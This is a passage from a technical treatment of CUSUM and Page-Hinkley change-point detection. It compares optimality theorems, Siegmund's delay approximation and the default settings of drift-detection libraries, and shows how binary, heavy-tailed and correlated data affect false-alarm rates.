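The figure of 1,382 cannot be right. A timer that ignores the data and raises an alarm at observation 1,000 has an ARL of 1,000 and a worst-case delay of 1,000, which occurs when the change is at the start. CUSUM is exactly optimal, so at the same ARL its worst-case delay can be at most 1,000.

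An approximation due to the statistician David Siegmund is much better. If the sum of x − δ/2 triggers an alarm at b, the expected number of observations until the alarm is about

(exp(−2ϑH) + 2ϑH − 1) / (2ϑ²), with H = b/σ + 1.166.

Here ϑ is the mean increment of the sum in units of σ. Its value before the change, −δ/(2σ), gives the ARL, and its value after the change, +δ/(2σ), gives the delay. The constant 1.166 allows for the sum overshooting the threshold because it moves in jumps. For a 1σ shift, an ARL of 1,000 requires b = 5.06σ, and the delay is about 10.5 observations. For a 0.1σ shift, the same ARL requires b = 19.7σ, and the delay is about 243 observations.

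In *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) computed the delays by solving integral equations. These are the continuous version of the equations for E(w) in the running example. The table compares the computed delays for γ = 1,000 with the two formulas.

| Shift | log γ / KL | Siegmund's approximation | Numerical solution |
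| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1σ | 13.8 | 10.5 | 10.25 |
| 0.5σ | 55.3 | 31.1 | 30.58 |
| 0.1σ | 1,382 | 243 | 242.97 |
| 0.01σ | 138,155 | 818 | 818.6 |

The first-order formula is least accurate for the smallest shift, where it is too high by a factor of almost 170. Siegmund's approximation is off by at most 2%, and it is most accurate for that same shift.

### Why the limit misleads for small shifts

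Siegmund's formula shows where the error comes from. Let h be the threshold in log-likelihood units again, and let y = h + 1.166 · δ/σ. Then

ARL = (e^y − y − 1)/KL and delay = (e^(−y) + y − 1)/KL.

When γ · KL is large, y is close to log(γ · KL), and the delay is close to

(log(γ · KL) − 1)/KL.

The first-order formula has log γ where this one has log(γ · KL) − 1. When the shift is small, each observation carries little evidence, so the sum rises slowly, whether because of a real shift or by chance. 1/KL can be thought of as roughly the number of observations taken up by one chance rise that could cause a false alarm. A stretch of 1,000 observations has room for about 500 such rises with a 1σ shift but only about five with a 0.1σ shift. With so few opportunities for a false alarm, a low threshold is enough to keep false alarms rare.

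The threshold h that gives an ARL of 1,000 is 5.06 for the 1σ shift and 1.97 for the 0.1σ shift. The threshold from the proof, log γ = 6.91, guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000 but is higher than necessary. By Siegmund's approximation, it gives an ARL of about 6,400 for the 1σ shift and about 223,000 for the 0.1σ shift.

As γ grows, the difference between the two formulas stays fixed while the delay increases, so their ratio tends to 1, but very slowly. For the true delay to reach 90% of log γ / KL, the ARL would have to be more than 20 million for a 1σ shift and about 10^27 for a 0.1σ shift.

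The first-order formula is better at predicting how much a stricter requirement lengthens the delay. A tenfold increase in γ should add log 10 / KL to the delay, which is 4.6 observations for a 1σ shift. In the numerical results, raising γ from 1,000 to 10,000 increases the delay from 10.25 to 14.83, a difference of 4.58.

The running example is a small change, with a KL divergence of 0.0282. For the 30-point CUSUM, which has an ARL of about 2,650, the first-order estimate of the delay, log γ / KL, is 280 requests. The actual delay is 118. The corrected formula also gives about 118, though the close match is partly luck because the formula is for Gaussian data. An operator who planned around the first-order estimate would expect about 28 extra failures before the alarm, but the true average is about 12.

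### CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts compared

Moustakides and colleagues ran the same calculations for the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. For both procedures, a change at the start takes longest to detect on average, and Lorden's and Pollak's delays are equal. The table again uses γ = 1,000.

| Shift | CUSUM, worst-case delay | Shiryaev-Roberts, worst-case delay | CUSUM, stationary delay | Shiryaev-Roberts, stationary delay |
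| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1σ | 10.25 | 11.14 | 9.79 | 9.64 |
| 0.5σ | 30.58 | 34.13 | 27.96 | 27.35 |
| 0.1σ | 242.97 | 298.5 | 206.4 | 193.5 |
| 0.01σ | 818.6 | 954.57 | 682.9 | 485.06 |

Each procedure performs best on the measure for which it has an exact optimality theorem. CUSUM also has a shorter delay than Shiryaev-Roberts on Pollak's measure, even though Shiryaev-Roberts is second-order optimal there. For a 0.1σ shift, Shiryaev-Roberts takes about 56 observations longer than CUSUM, so its delay exceeds the best possible by at least that much.

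The last column also gives a lower bound on Pollak's measure. The stationary delay is a weighted average of the conditional delays over all times of change, so it cannot exceed the longest of them, which is Pollak's measure. Since Shiryaev-Roberts has the shortest stationary delay, no rule with the same ARL can have a Pollak delay below the Shiryaev-Roberts stationary delay. For a 1σ shift, CUSUM's delay is therefore at most 6% above the best possible. For a 0.1σ shift it could be up to 26% above, so a procedure such as SR-r could improve on it by more.

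For a 0.01σ shift, a timer that raises an alarm every 1,000 observations, regardless of the data, detects a change in the distant future after about 500 observations on average. Shiryaev-Roberts takes 485, and CUSUM takes 683. The data hardly help at this false-alarm rate, and a monitor that has to find so small a shift needs a much longer ARL for its alarms to be informative.

### The theorems do not require Gaussian data

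Ritov's theorem does not require the two distributions to be normal, though people often think CUSUM's optimality depends on normality, perhaps because so many worked examples use a Gaussian mean shift. The proofs above rely on a finite, positive KL divergence and on the likelihood ratio averaging 1 before the change, which it does whatever the shape of f0 and f1.

The 30-point CUSUM, for example, uses scores of +3 and −1, which are exactly proportional to the log-likelihood ratios for a rise in the error rate from 0.2 to about 0.305. For that change, no rule with an ARL at least as long has a shorter Lorden delay. The scores are slightly off for a rise from 0.2 to 0.3, where the exact ratio is 3.04 to 1. The one complication with binary outcomes is that CUSUM's ARL moves in steps as the threshold rises, so a simple threshold cannot match every γ exactly.

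The score x − δ/2 does depend on the Gaussian assumption. If response times follow an exponential distribution and their mean rises from 1 second to 1.5, the score is x/3 − 0.405. The slack is then 1.216 seconds rather than the midpoint, 1.25. A CUSUM with the wrong score may still work well, but the theorems do not cover it. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) replaces the log-likelihood ratio with an approximation, so it claims only a bound on the extra delay, not optimality.

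### The premises

The exact theorem for CUSUM rests on five premises:

1. The observations are independent, apart from any influence of past data on when the change comes.
2. The monitor knows f0, the distribution before the change.
3. The monitor knows f1, the distribution after the change, including the size of the shift.
4. The monitor sees every observation, whatever the system does.
5. The data switch from f0 to f1 once, abruptly, and never switch back.

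A deployed system can violate several of these assumptions at once. The service with five options has to estimate its normal error rate and guess in advance how large a rise will be. It gets no data on the four options it is not using.

*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) uses a CUSUM to monitor models that estimate the state of a radio channel. Its guarantees assume independent data with limited tails. In simulations that made the data approximately independent, the detector met its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 cases after calibration on 100 windows of data. A calibration that allowed for heavier tails raised this to 128, and with 200 windows it reached all 135. The guarantees would not apply to data from a single user who stays connected, because those data would be dependent.

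Even when all five premises hold, the theorem concerns only the time of the alarm. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky write that what happens afterward is "of no concern" in the standard formulation. The service might respond to a prompt and correct alarm by switching to a worse option or discarding estimates that were still good. In Darabi and colleagues' simulations, adapting the model through further training on incoming data had increased its error after 200 steps.

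## The Page-Hinkley test and whether CUSUM's optimality carries over to it

Machine-learning software often offers CUSUM under the name Page-Hinkley test, and researchers have also claimed optimality for it under that name. *Multi-armed Bandit, Dynamic Environments and Meta-Bandits* (Hartland, Gelly and colleagues, 2006) defines the test with a mean estimated as the data arrive. Citing Lorden's 1971 article, it says the test "provably ensures the minimal expected time before detection" at a given false-alarm rate. But Lorden's result assumes that the distributions before and after the change are known, and it holds only in the limit of very rare false alarms.

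One version of the Page-Hinkley test is exactly CUSUM, so CUSUM's optimality theorems apply to it. The version in common software libraries differs from CUSUM in several ways, and we can work out how much each difference worsens detection for the service with five options.

### Page, Hinkley and the running minimum

Franck and colleagues trace the name to Page's 1954 article and David Hinkley's 1971 study of the method. Papers on quality control often cite Page but not Hinkley.

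Hinkley's doctoral thesis, *Problems Associated with Points of Discontinuity* (1969), was mainly about estimating when the mean had changed, whereas Page's work was about testing whether it had. If the distributions before and after the change are both known, the maximum likelihood estimate of the change time is the moment when the total evidence for a change was lowest.

Drift papers usually write the test in a form that tracks this low point. Let μ0 be the normal mean and k the slack, so each observation x contributes s = x − μ0 − k. Let S be the running total of these contributions, which can fall below zero, and let M be the lowest value S has reached so far, including its starting value of zero. The monitor raises an alarm when U = S − M exceeds the threshold.

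This is the CUSUM recursion in another form. When a new observation arrives, the total becomes S + s. If that is above M, the minimum stays where it was and U grows by s. If it is below M, it becomes the new minimum and U is zero. In both cases

U = max(0, U + s).

In the ten-request example from the first section, the total is lowest after request 6, which is also the last time CUSUM is zero. If the monitor raises an alarm at request 10, Hinkley's estimate puts the change between requests 6 and 7.

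Some definitions, including the one Franck and colleagues give, take the minimum only from the first observation onward, so the result can differ from CUSUM by that observation's contribution.

### How the drift literature parted from quality control

The two fields use the same formula but choose its constants differently. In quality control, according to Franck and colleagues, μ0 is a target or an estimate from preliminary data. Engineers set the slack to half the smallest shift they want to detect quickly, and choose the threshold to give the required ARL. For normally distributed data, they often express the slack and threshold as multiples of the standard deviation.

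In the drift literature, μ0 is most often the average of all observations so far, including the current one. Franck and colleagues think it is more reasonable to leave the current one out. They also find "little to no discussion" of the data's variability, although a threshold is meaningless without knowing it. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, is a partial exception. It warns that high variance can cause false alarms and advises tuning the slack to the expected size of the change and the acceptable level of false positives.

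Drift papers also often describe the test as one for normal data, as Franck and colleagues point out. The documentation of Menelaus, a Python library for drift detection, calls it a method for a "sequential Gaussian signal". But CUSUM's theorems do not require normality, and a stream of successes and failures suits the formula well. With x = 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the log-likelihood ratio for a rise in the error rate from 0.2 to 0.3 is

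0.539 · (x − 0.248).

Apart from the factor 0.539, which only changes the units, this is the Page-Hinkley contribution with μ0 = 0.2 and a slack of 0.048.

### What the libraries compute

The documentation of scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.PageHinkley* lists four default settings: a minimum of 30 observations, a slack of 0.005, a threshold of 50 and a forgetting factor of 0.9999. The current documentation of CapyMOA's *PageHinkley* and the R function *hcp_page_hinkley* have the same defaults. They also appear in Haug (2022), in *module change_detection.tornado.page_hinkley*, which copies its code from another framework and has only the placeholder "Todo" as its description of the minimum sample size.

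It is not obvious from the documentation what the forgetting factor does. Scikit-multiflow's description is that it weights "the observed value and the mean", and Franck and colleagues found its use unclear. The code is easier to follow. *Page-Hinkley Test for Change Detection*, an R version based on scikit-multiflow's, does the following with each new value x:

1. It updates the ordinary average of all values since the last alarm, with x included.
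2. It replaces the sum by max(0, 0.9999 · sum + x − average − 0.005).
3. It raises an alarm if the sum exceeds 50 and the minimum sample size has been reached.

After an alarm, the Page-Hinkley test discards both the sum and the average. The forgetting factor applies only to the sum, so the average gives every observation equal weight.

CapyMOA's version may lack the floor at zero. The example in its documentation gives the detector 999 random zeros and ones, followed by random whole numbers from 4 to 7. Each new value exceeds the old average by about five, so a sum that started at zero or above would pass the alarm threshold of 50 after about 11 of them, and after 15 at the latest. The documented alarm comes at the sixteenth. The most likely explanation is that the sum was well below zero when the jump came. Without a floor, the detector is a running total with slow forgetting, which can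 sink far below zero before a change and must then climb back before it raises an alarm. In the running example, even with a known mean, its expected delay for a change in the distant future would be about 1,050 requests.

### The defaults with a known mean

To see what the default slack and threshold do by themselves, suppose the mean is known to be 0.2, the sum has its floor, and nothing is forgotten. A failure then adds 0.795 to the sum and a success subtracts 0.205. The table gives the ARL and the expected delay after a rise to 0.3, starting from a sum of zero. The last row is the CUSUM with scores of +3 and −1, rescaled so that its threshold of 52 points becomes 13. The figures in that row come from solving the equations for E(w), and the others come from Siegmund's approximation, adjusted for binary data.

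| Slack | Threshold | ARL | Expected delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 (default) | 50 (default) | about 59,000 | about 520 requests |
| 0.001 | 50 (default) | about 20,000 | about 500 requests |
| 0.05 | 13 | about 62,000 | 227 requests |

The tuned detector finds the change in less than half the time, with slightly fewer false alarms. The service has about 23 extra failures before the alarm, compared with 52 under the defaults.

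The default slack of 0.005 suits a rise from 0.20 to 0.21, because the best slack is close to half the shift. For that change, the exact optimality theorem also applies to the default detector, as long as the mean is known and the detector does not discount old data. The default detector takes about 7,000 requests to detect such a rise, while the tuned detector takes about 20,000. An operator who keeps the default is therefore looking for a change of one percentage point, perhaps without knowing it. For a rise to 0.3, the default detector does not meet the theorem's assumption that f1 is known.

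The second row of the table shows the effect of lowering only the slack. *STUDD* (2021), a study of drift detection, runs scikit-multiflow's test on error rates with a slack of 0.001 and the other settings at their defaults. In the running example, this change would shorten the delay by about 20 requests and triple the rate of false alarms.

Menelaus defaults to a slack of 0.01 and a threshold of 20, but its code multiplies the threshold by the running mean. At an error rate of 0.2, the effective threshold is therefore 4. If the mean has settled, the ARL is only about 140 requests, which means about 70 false alarms a day at 10,000 requests a day. If the data have a negative mean, the threshold is also negative, and the detector raises an alarm as soon as its minimum sample size allows.

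### An average that follows the change

The running average only estimates f0, which violates the premise that f0 is known. After 1,000 requests at an error rate of 0.2, the average has a standard error of √(0.16/1,000), or about 0.013, more than twice the default slack of 0.005. In about a third of cases, the average is too low by more than the slack. If the service stopped updating the average at that point, the sum in those cases would drift upward even if the error rate had not changed. An average frozen one standard error too low would cut the ARL from 59,000 to about 5,000.

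An average that keeps updating harms the ARL much less. When the average is too low, later observations tend to push the sum up, and when it is too high they tend to hold the sum down, but these errors balance over many runs. The differences between each observation and the average of the earlier ones have mean zero and are uncorrelated, and for normal data they are independent. Including the current observation in the average only shrinks the difference at observation t by a factor of 1 − 1/t. The sum therefore varies about as much as it would with a known mean, and false alarms are about as frequent.

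Koning (2020), in *The innovation cumulative sum chart*, addresses a related problem for normal data with an unknown mean. Replacing the mean with an estimate changes how the cumulative sum behaves when no change has occurred. To fix this, Koning sums the innovations, meaning the part of each observation that earlier ones did not predict.

The running average does its real damage after a change, because it follows the data to their new level. Suppose that the error rate rises from 0.2 to 0.3 after ν requests. After m more, the average has risen by 0.1 · m/(ν + m), and the expected contribution of the next request has fallen from 0.095 to about

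0.1 · ν/(ν + m) − 0.005.

Adding up these contributions shows roughly when the sum reaches 50. The table ignores random variation and the forgetting factor.

| Requests before the change | Requests from the change to the alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | about 535 |
| 1,000 | about 700 |
| 500 | about 985 |
| 300 | about 1,800 |
| fewer than about 240 | the average path never reaches 50 |

In the last row, the average catches up with the failure rate of 0.3 before there is enough evidence to raise an alarm. From then on, the monitor uses 0.3 as its baseline, and only a chance run of failures will set it off. The same can happen after every alarm, because the software then starts a new average.

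This matters for the optimality claim because Lorden's and Pollak's measures both use the delay for the worst possible change time. That could be just before the first observation, when a monitor that relies on a running average has no record of the old error rate. The default detector then takes more than 30,000 requests on average to raise an alarm, compared with about 520 when it knows the mean. No monitor that learns its baseline only from the stream could do well in this case. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem, which assumes that f0 is known.

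A better slack does not solve the problem. With a slack of 0.05 and a threshold of 13, the contributions turn negative once the average has moved halfway to the new rate. On the average path, the sum reaches the threshold only if the old rate lasted at least about 600 requests. If it lasted 1,000, the delay is about 300 requests instead of 227. That is still much faster than with the defaults, but the tuned detector needs a longer stable record to work at all.

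### Forgetting evidence and waiting for a minimum sample

A forgetting factor of 0.9999 has more effect as the sum grows. When the sum is close to 50, it removes 0.005 per request, which doubles the slack. With a known mean, this raises the ARL in the running example from about 59,000 to roughly 150,000 and the delay from 520 to about 535 requests. This is a good tradeoff, but a tuned CUSUM with the same ARL would have a delay of only about 260 requests.

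A forgetting factor changes the CUSUM rule by discounting older observations, so the optimality theorem no longer applies. CUSUM gives full weight to every observation since its sum was last zero. The theorem assumes that a change is permanent, so those observations stay relevant and there is no reason to discount them. Discounting may be sensible when changes fade or the baseline drifts, but the theorem does not cover those cases.

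Forgetting also makes two otherwise equivalent ways of writing the test behave differently. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) applies the forgetting factor to a sum with a floor, as the R code does. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies it to a total without a floor and then subtracts the running minimum. In the second version, a negative total shrinks toward zero while the old minimum stays where it was, so the gap between them can widen without any new evidence. With the same data and settings, and a minimum that starts at zero, the second version never alarms later than the first and may alarm much sooner. An operator who uses the same threshold in both can therefore get very different false-alarm rates.

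With the default threshold of 50, the minimum sample size of 30 has no effect on a stream of successes and failures. Each request adds less than 1 to the sum, so an alarm needs more than 50 requests. With a lower threshold or larger data values, the minimum can block early alarms that CUSUM would raise, and the theorem does not cover the resulting rule.

### Settings that depend on the units

The default slack of 0.005 and threshold of 50 are in the units of the data. Suppose the service monitors response times that average 0.2 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the average rises by two standard deviations to 0.3. A tuned CUSUM with an ARL of 59,000 would detect the shift in about five requests. Page-Hinkley with the default settings and a known mean would take about 525.

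If an engineer records the same times in milliseconds, the threshold of 50 is only one standard deviation. Ordinary variation would then cause a false alarm about every five requests if the minimum sample size didn't keep the alarms further apart.

CapyMOA's example shows the effect of scale. The detector restarts after the alarm that follows the jump, then raises a false alarm 671 observations later. The values from 4 to 7 have a variance of 1.25, compared with 0.16 for the errors in the running example. For a CUSUM with the default slack and threshold, the larger variance reduces the ARL from about 59,000 to about 2,400.

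One remedy is to standardize the data and choose the settings on a stretch in which nothing changed. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a paper on wireless networks, does this for its baseline Page-Hinkley test. It averages the data in blocks of 100, standardizes the averages, and sets the slack to 0.3 and the threshold to 10 so that the test raises no more false alarms than its competitor on 20 stationary recordings. Because the data are correlated, the test raised about ten times as many alarms without the block averaging. Calibrating the test this way makes the comparison fair without making the test optimal.

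### The version that inherits the theorem

The exact theorem applies to a Page-Hinkley test with a known mean, independent data, a slack derived from the likelihood ratio and no forgetting. The threshold then sets the ARL. In the running example, the mean is 0.2, the slack is 0.048 and the threshold is about 13 for an ARL near 60,000. When the log-likelihood ratio is not linear in x, as with a change in variance, no choice of slack makes the theorem apply, and the monitor has to sum the log-likelihood ratio itself.

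When the parameters are unknown, the guarantees are weaker. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) notes that variants of CUSUM for that case are asymptotically optimal at best. Asymptotic optimality has to be proved for each variant, and this is harder for the Page-Hinkley test, which uses a running average because the distribution before the change is unknown. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review, reports no study of how to obtain a recursive formula when that distribution is unknown. The Page-Hinkley test gets its recursive formula by treating the current average as if it were the true mean.

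Scikit-multiflow, CapyMOA and Menelaus have no setting for a known mean, so no choice of settings produces the optimal detector exactly. The operator of a service with a long, stable record can come close by turning off forgetting where the library allows it and choosing the slack and threshold for the service's own data. The operator can also implement the CUSUM recursion directly, which takes one line of code.

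## Binary, heavy-tailed and correlated data

An operator who implements CUSUM directly still has to choose the score to sum. CUSUM remains exactly optimal on non-normal data as long as the score is the log-likelihood ratio of the known distributions. A detector designed for normal data can raise false alarms several times as often as intended when it is run on non-normal data.

### Scores for failures and counts

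For a stream of failures (x = 1) and successes (x = 0), Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, rescale the log-likelihood ratio to x − g. If the failure rate rises from p0 to p1, then

g = log((1 − p0)/(1 − p1)) / log(p1(1 − p0)/(p0(1 − p1))).

For a rise from 0.2 to 0.3, g is 0.248, as in the Page-Hinkley form, so a failure adds 0.752 and a success subtracts 0.248. Reynolds and Stoumbos showed in 1999 that adjusting p1 slightly can make g equal to 1/m for a whole number m, which puts the sum on an evenly spaced grid. With p1 = 0.305, g is 1/4, and multiplying the steps by 4 gives the scores of +3 and −1.

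Reynolds and Stoumbos also found that this CUSUM detects a rise substantially faster than the older practice of grouping items into samples and checking each sample's failure count against a limit. It is also faster than a CUSUM applied to the grouped samples.

Sometimes a service records only failures, for example because users report them, and has no count of successful requests. If requests arrive at random at a steady known rate, the failures form a Poisson process. Each failure adds log 1.5 = 0.405 to the sum, which also falls steadily by 0.5 over the average time between failures at the old rate. After the change, the sum rises by an average of 0.0216 per request, 23% less than the 0.0282 it would rise if successes were also recorded.

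El Karoui, Loisel and Salhi (2017) proved in *Minimax optimality in robust detection of a disorder time* that CUSUM is exactly optimal for this problem as well. Their theorem allows the underlying rate to vary, as traffic does over a day, provided the change multiplies it by a fixed factor. Both the delay and the time to a false alarm are measured in events, not hours. The proof had been missing for a rise in the rate, though other researchers had considered the result proven. When the rate rises, each event makes the sum jump, so the sum can pass the threshold without ever equaling it, and the functions that describe the detector's performance are not continuous.

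### When no threshold gives the required ARL

The 30-point CUSUM has an ARL of about 2,650 requests. A threshold of 29 points gives an ARL of about 2,280, and 31 points gives about 3,070. No threshold gives an ARL of 2,500, because the sum takes only whole numbers, so a threshold of 29.5 works like one of 30.

The optimality theorem applies without adjustment at ARLs of 2,280, 2,650 and 3,070, for the change to 0.305 that the scores fit. For a required ARL of 2,500, exact optimality requires randomization. A monitor has this ARL if it always raises an alarm at 30 points or more and raises one with probability 0.32 each time the sum lands on exactly 29. Randomizing does no harm in the game behind Ritov's proof, because at the boundary the player does equally well by raising the alarm or waiting.

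The delay after a rise to 0.3 is 113 requests with a threshold of 29 points and 118 with 30. Rounding up therefore adds at most five requests to the delay, and few operators would bother with the alternative. If the scores are left unrounded, at 0.4055 and −0.1335, the sum can take many more values and the steps are smaller. Formulas derived for continuous data can still be slightly inaccurate. For the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, *A Note on the Run Length to False Alarm* (Yakir, 1995) gives a way to calculate the ARL on a grid.

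### Guessed rates and moving averages

A wrong guess about the error rates degrades detection far more than rounding does. *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos, 2026) describes a detector called CUMAD, which uses a model's reconstruction error to mark each observation as normal or anomalous. It assumes that the share of anomalies is 0.2 before the change and 0.8 after it. With those rates, an anomaly and a normal observation carry equal and opposite evidence, so the sum goes up or down by the same amount each time.

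On the service's failures, such a detector with a threshold of five steps has an ARL of 2,265 requests, close to that of the 29-point CUSUM. But after the failure rate rises to 0.3, it takes 286 requests to raise an alarm, compared with 113 for the CUSUM. Its sum drifts upward only if more than half the requests fail, so at 0.3 an alarm depends on a chance run of failures.

Another common chart for error streams is the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which updates its value Z to (1 − λ)Z + λx and raises an alarm when Z gets too high. With λ = 0.05 and an error rate of 0.2, Z has a standard deviation of 0.064, so a conventional limit three standard deviations above the mean is 0.392. A normally distributed Z would exceed this limit 0.135% of the time. But Z is slightly skewed to the right because failures are rarer than successes, and a standard correction for skewness raises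 this to about 0.33%, two and a half times as high.

Huberts (2018) argues that a control chart can perform badly even when its statistic is almost normal, because false alarms depend on the far tail of the distribution. Averaging therefore helps less here than it does with many other statistical methods. *Robustness of the EWMA control chart for individual observations* (Human, Kritzinger and Chakraborti, 2011) also advises caution about EWMA charts for some kinds of non-normal data.

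### How the tail sets the ARL

The proof that log γ is a high enough threshold used the fact that the likelihood ratio averages 1 before the change. With any other score Y, one can look for a positive number r such that

E[exp(r · Y)] = 1,

where the average is over data from before the change. Baron and Malov (2025), in *Practical Properties of the CUSUM Process*, explain when it exists. As a function of r, the average is convex, equals 1 at r = 0 and at first falls, because the score is negative on average. If the score is sometimes positive and large values are rare enough, the curve turns and reaches 1 again at exactly one point.

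Replacing the likelihood ratio with exp(r · Y) in the earlier proof gives ARL ≥ exp(r · h). If Y is the log-likelihood ratio, r is 1. With a smaller r, the ARL grows more slowly as the threshold rises. The value of r is sensitive to the upper tail of Y because the exponential weights rare large scores heavily.

Suppose response times have a mean and standard deviation of one second, and an engineer wants to detect a rise in the mean to two seconds. The engineer subtracts 1.5 from each time and sets the threshold at 5.06, which would give an ARL of 1,000 if the times were normally distributed. With exponentially distributed times, r is 0.583 instead of 1, and the ARL is about 193.

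| Detector for exponential times | Threshold | ARL | Delay after a rise to 2 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal score, threshold for normal data | 5.06 | about 193 | about 10 observations |
| Normal score, corrected threshold | 7.78 | 1,000 | 15.1 observations |
| Exponential score | 8.74 | 1,000 | 15.0 observations |

The last detector, which subtracts 1.386 instead of 1.5, is optimal. In this example, a detector with the wrong score performs almost as well once its threshold is right, so nearly all the loss in performance comes from calibrating the threshold on the wrong distribution.

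In *Distribution-Free Monitoring of Univariate Processes*, Qiu and Li simulated a two-sided CUSUM designed to have an ARL of 500 on normal data. Its actual ARL was 396 on heavy-tailed data from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, and 349 on strongly skewed data from a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Each observation was an average of five measurements, which brings the data closer to normal. With single measurements, the ARL falls further below 500.

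Darabi and colleagues had the same problem in their wireless simulations. When the radio signal was strong, most of the variation in the monitored statistic came from the model's errors, which were skewed and heavy-tailed, and in the worst case the ARL was a fifth of its target. Estimating r from the calibration data raised that worst case to 45% of the target. It also raised the thresholds, by a median of 83% at the strongest signal tested and 19% at the weakest. Delay increased by a median of 22% in the run where they measured it.

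For the t-distribution, no positive r exists, because the average of exp(r · Y) is infinite for every positive r. A single observation can then carry the sum from zero past any threshold. With four degrees of freedom and a slack of half a standard deviation, an ARL of one million requires a threshold of at least 29 standard deviations, compared with 12 for normal data.

### What clipping buys and costs

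Clipping replaces every value beyond a chosen limit with that limit. The scores are then bounded, so r exists for any distribution as long as, before the change, the clipped score is still negative on average and sometimes positive.

If the service clips response times at five seconds, one stray response of 60 seconds adds 3.5 to the sum instead of 58.5 and cannot trigger an alarm by itself at a threshold of 7.78. But if a fault makes every response take 60 seconds, the alarm comes after three responses instead of one. Clipping also prevents the monitor from detecting a change entirely above the limit, such as a rise from 10 seconds to 60. Since clipping lowers the averages before and after the change by different amounts, the operator should choose the slack from the clipped data.

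If outliers are possible, some loss of speed in detecting large changes is unavoidable. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies streams in which up to a fraction ε of the observations may come from arbitrary distributions. For shifts that are small compared with the noise, but large enough to detect, the delay is of the order log(ν/α)/κ², where κ is the size of the shift and α limits the total probability of a false alarm. Heavy tails change that order only for large shifts. Beyond some shift size, the delay stops shrinking and stays near log(ν/α)/log(1/ε).

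That floor exists because n outliers in a row, which occur with a probability of about εⁿ, could look exactly like a large shift. With ε and α both at 1% and a change after 10,000 observations, the formula gives a delay of three observations, up to a constant factor. No detector can reliably find a shift smaller than a limit that depends on ε, because the outliers can hide or imitate it. Tang and colleagues prove lower bounds that match their detector's delay up to logarithmic factors. The result therefore describes how the delay grows, and it uses a different false-alarm criterion from the ARL.

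### Failures that come in clusters

A user whose request fails may send it again, and an outage may affect every request for several minutes. Failures then come in clusters, even if their overall rate is unchanged. CUSUM counts each failure in a cluster as new evidence, so the sum climbs higher by chance than it would with independent data.

The table shows how much this matters for the 30-point CUSUM and for a CUSUM that Mousavi and Reynolds designed to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2.5%. Both columns use a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a failure depends on the previous outcome.

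| Correlation between successive outcomes | ARL, 30-point CUSUM | ARL, Mousavi and Reynolds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | about 2,650 | 29,249 |
| 0.1 | about 1,390 | 12,661 |
| 0.3 | about 540 | 4,427 |
| 0.5 | about 266 | 2,271 |

In the running example, a correlation of 0.1 means the chance of failure is 28% after a failure and 18% after a success. An operator could easily overlook such a weak correlation, yet it nearly doubles the rate of false alarms. Correlation can also significantly affect charts for continuous measurements, including EWMA charts, according to *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997).

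The operator can raise the threshold until the ARL is right again, but Mousavi and Reynolds found that a CUSUM with scores based on the Markov chain is more efficient. With a correlation of 0.1 before and after a rise from 0.2 to 0.3, those scores are:

| | After a success | After a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | +0.405 | +0.279 |
| Success | −0.116 | −0.134 |

A failure that follows another failure counts for about a third less, because it was more likely to happen anyway. The simple recursion still works, since each score depends only on the current and previous outcomes.

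Lai's first-order theory of dependent data covers scores of this kind, provided that the dependence before and after the change is known. Mousavi and Reynolds also assume that the change does not affect the correlation. An outage that made failures both more frequent and more clustered would need different scores.

In *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure in Continuous Time*, Moustakides proves that CUSUM is exactly optimal for Itô processes, a class of continuous-time processes that are driven by continuous random noise and can be dependent over time. He measures delay by the KL divergence accumulated since the change instead of by elapsed time. The two measures are equivalent if evidence arrives at a constant rate, but otherwise the theorem does not show that CUSUM raises the alarm soonest.

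Another approach is to remove the correlation before monitoring. Qiu and Li did this with the exchange rate between the Korean won and the dollar. They fitted a model that predicts each day's rate from those of previous days, then monitored its prediction errors. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos monitor the errors of a trained model for the same reason, arguing that a good model's errors are nearly independent. Any dependence the model misses remains in the errors and can still shorten the ARL.

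### Bounds that hold without the exact distribution

Several results limit false alarms by assuming only a condition on the tails of the scores. A score is *sub-Gaussian* if its tails are no heavier than some normal distribution's, and *sub-exponential* if they are no heavier than some exponential distribution's. Bounded scores are sub-Gaussian, so clipping the scores enforces the condition, as Das and Ganguly (2026) point out in *OT-DETECT*.

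Darabi and colleagues prove their bound, ARL ≥ exp(r · h), for sub-exponential scores. Independence is not essential to it. It is enough that exp(r · Y) averages at most 1 given everything observed so far. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos give a threshold for scores that stay within an interval of width B and average −c before the change:

h = B² · log γ / (8c).

This guarantees an ARL of at least γ if the scores are independent. Das and Ganguly instead bound the probability of a false alarm within n observations by 2 · exp(−h²/(8V)), where V is the sum of the variance bounds for each observation. Their scores can be dependent, as long as each score's expected value given the past is never positive.

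None of these bounds proves that a detector is optimal, and the thresholds they give can be much higher than necessary. The table applies them to the scores of +3 and −1. The first row comes from solving the equations for E(w), and its threshold meets both requirements. The row for Baron and Malov uses their bound for log-likelihood ratios of independent data, which requires knowing f0 and f1.

| Basis for the threshold | Requirement | Threshold | Delay after a rise to 0.3 |
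| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact calculation | ARL of a million, and at most a 1% chance of a false alarm in 10,000 requests | 72 points | 327 requests |
| Baron and Malov | At most a 1% chance in 10,000 requests | 83 points | 382 requests |
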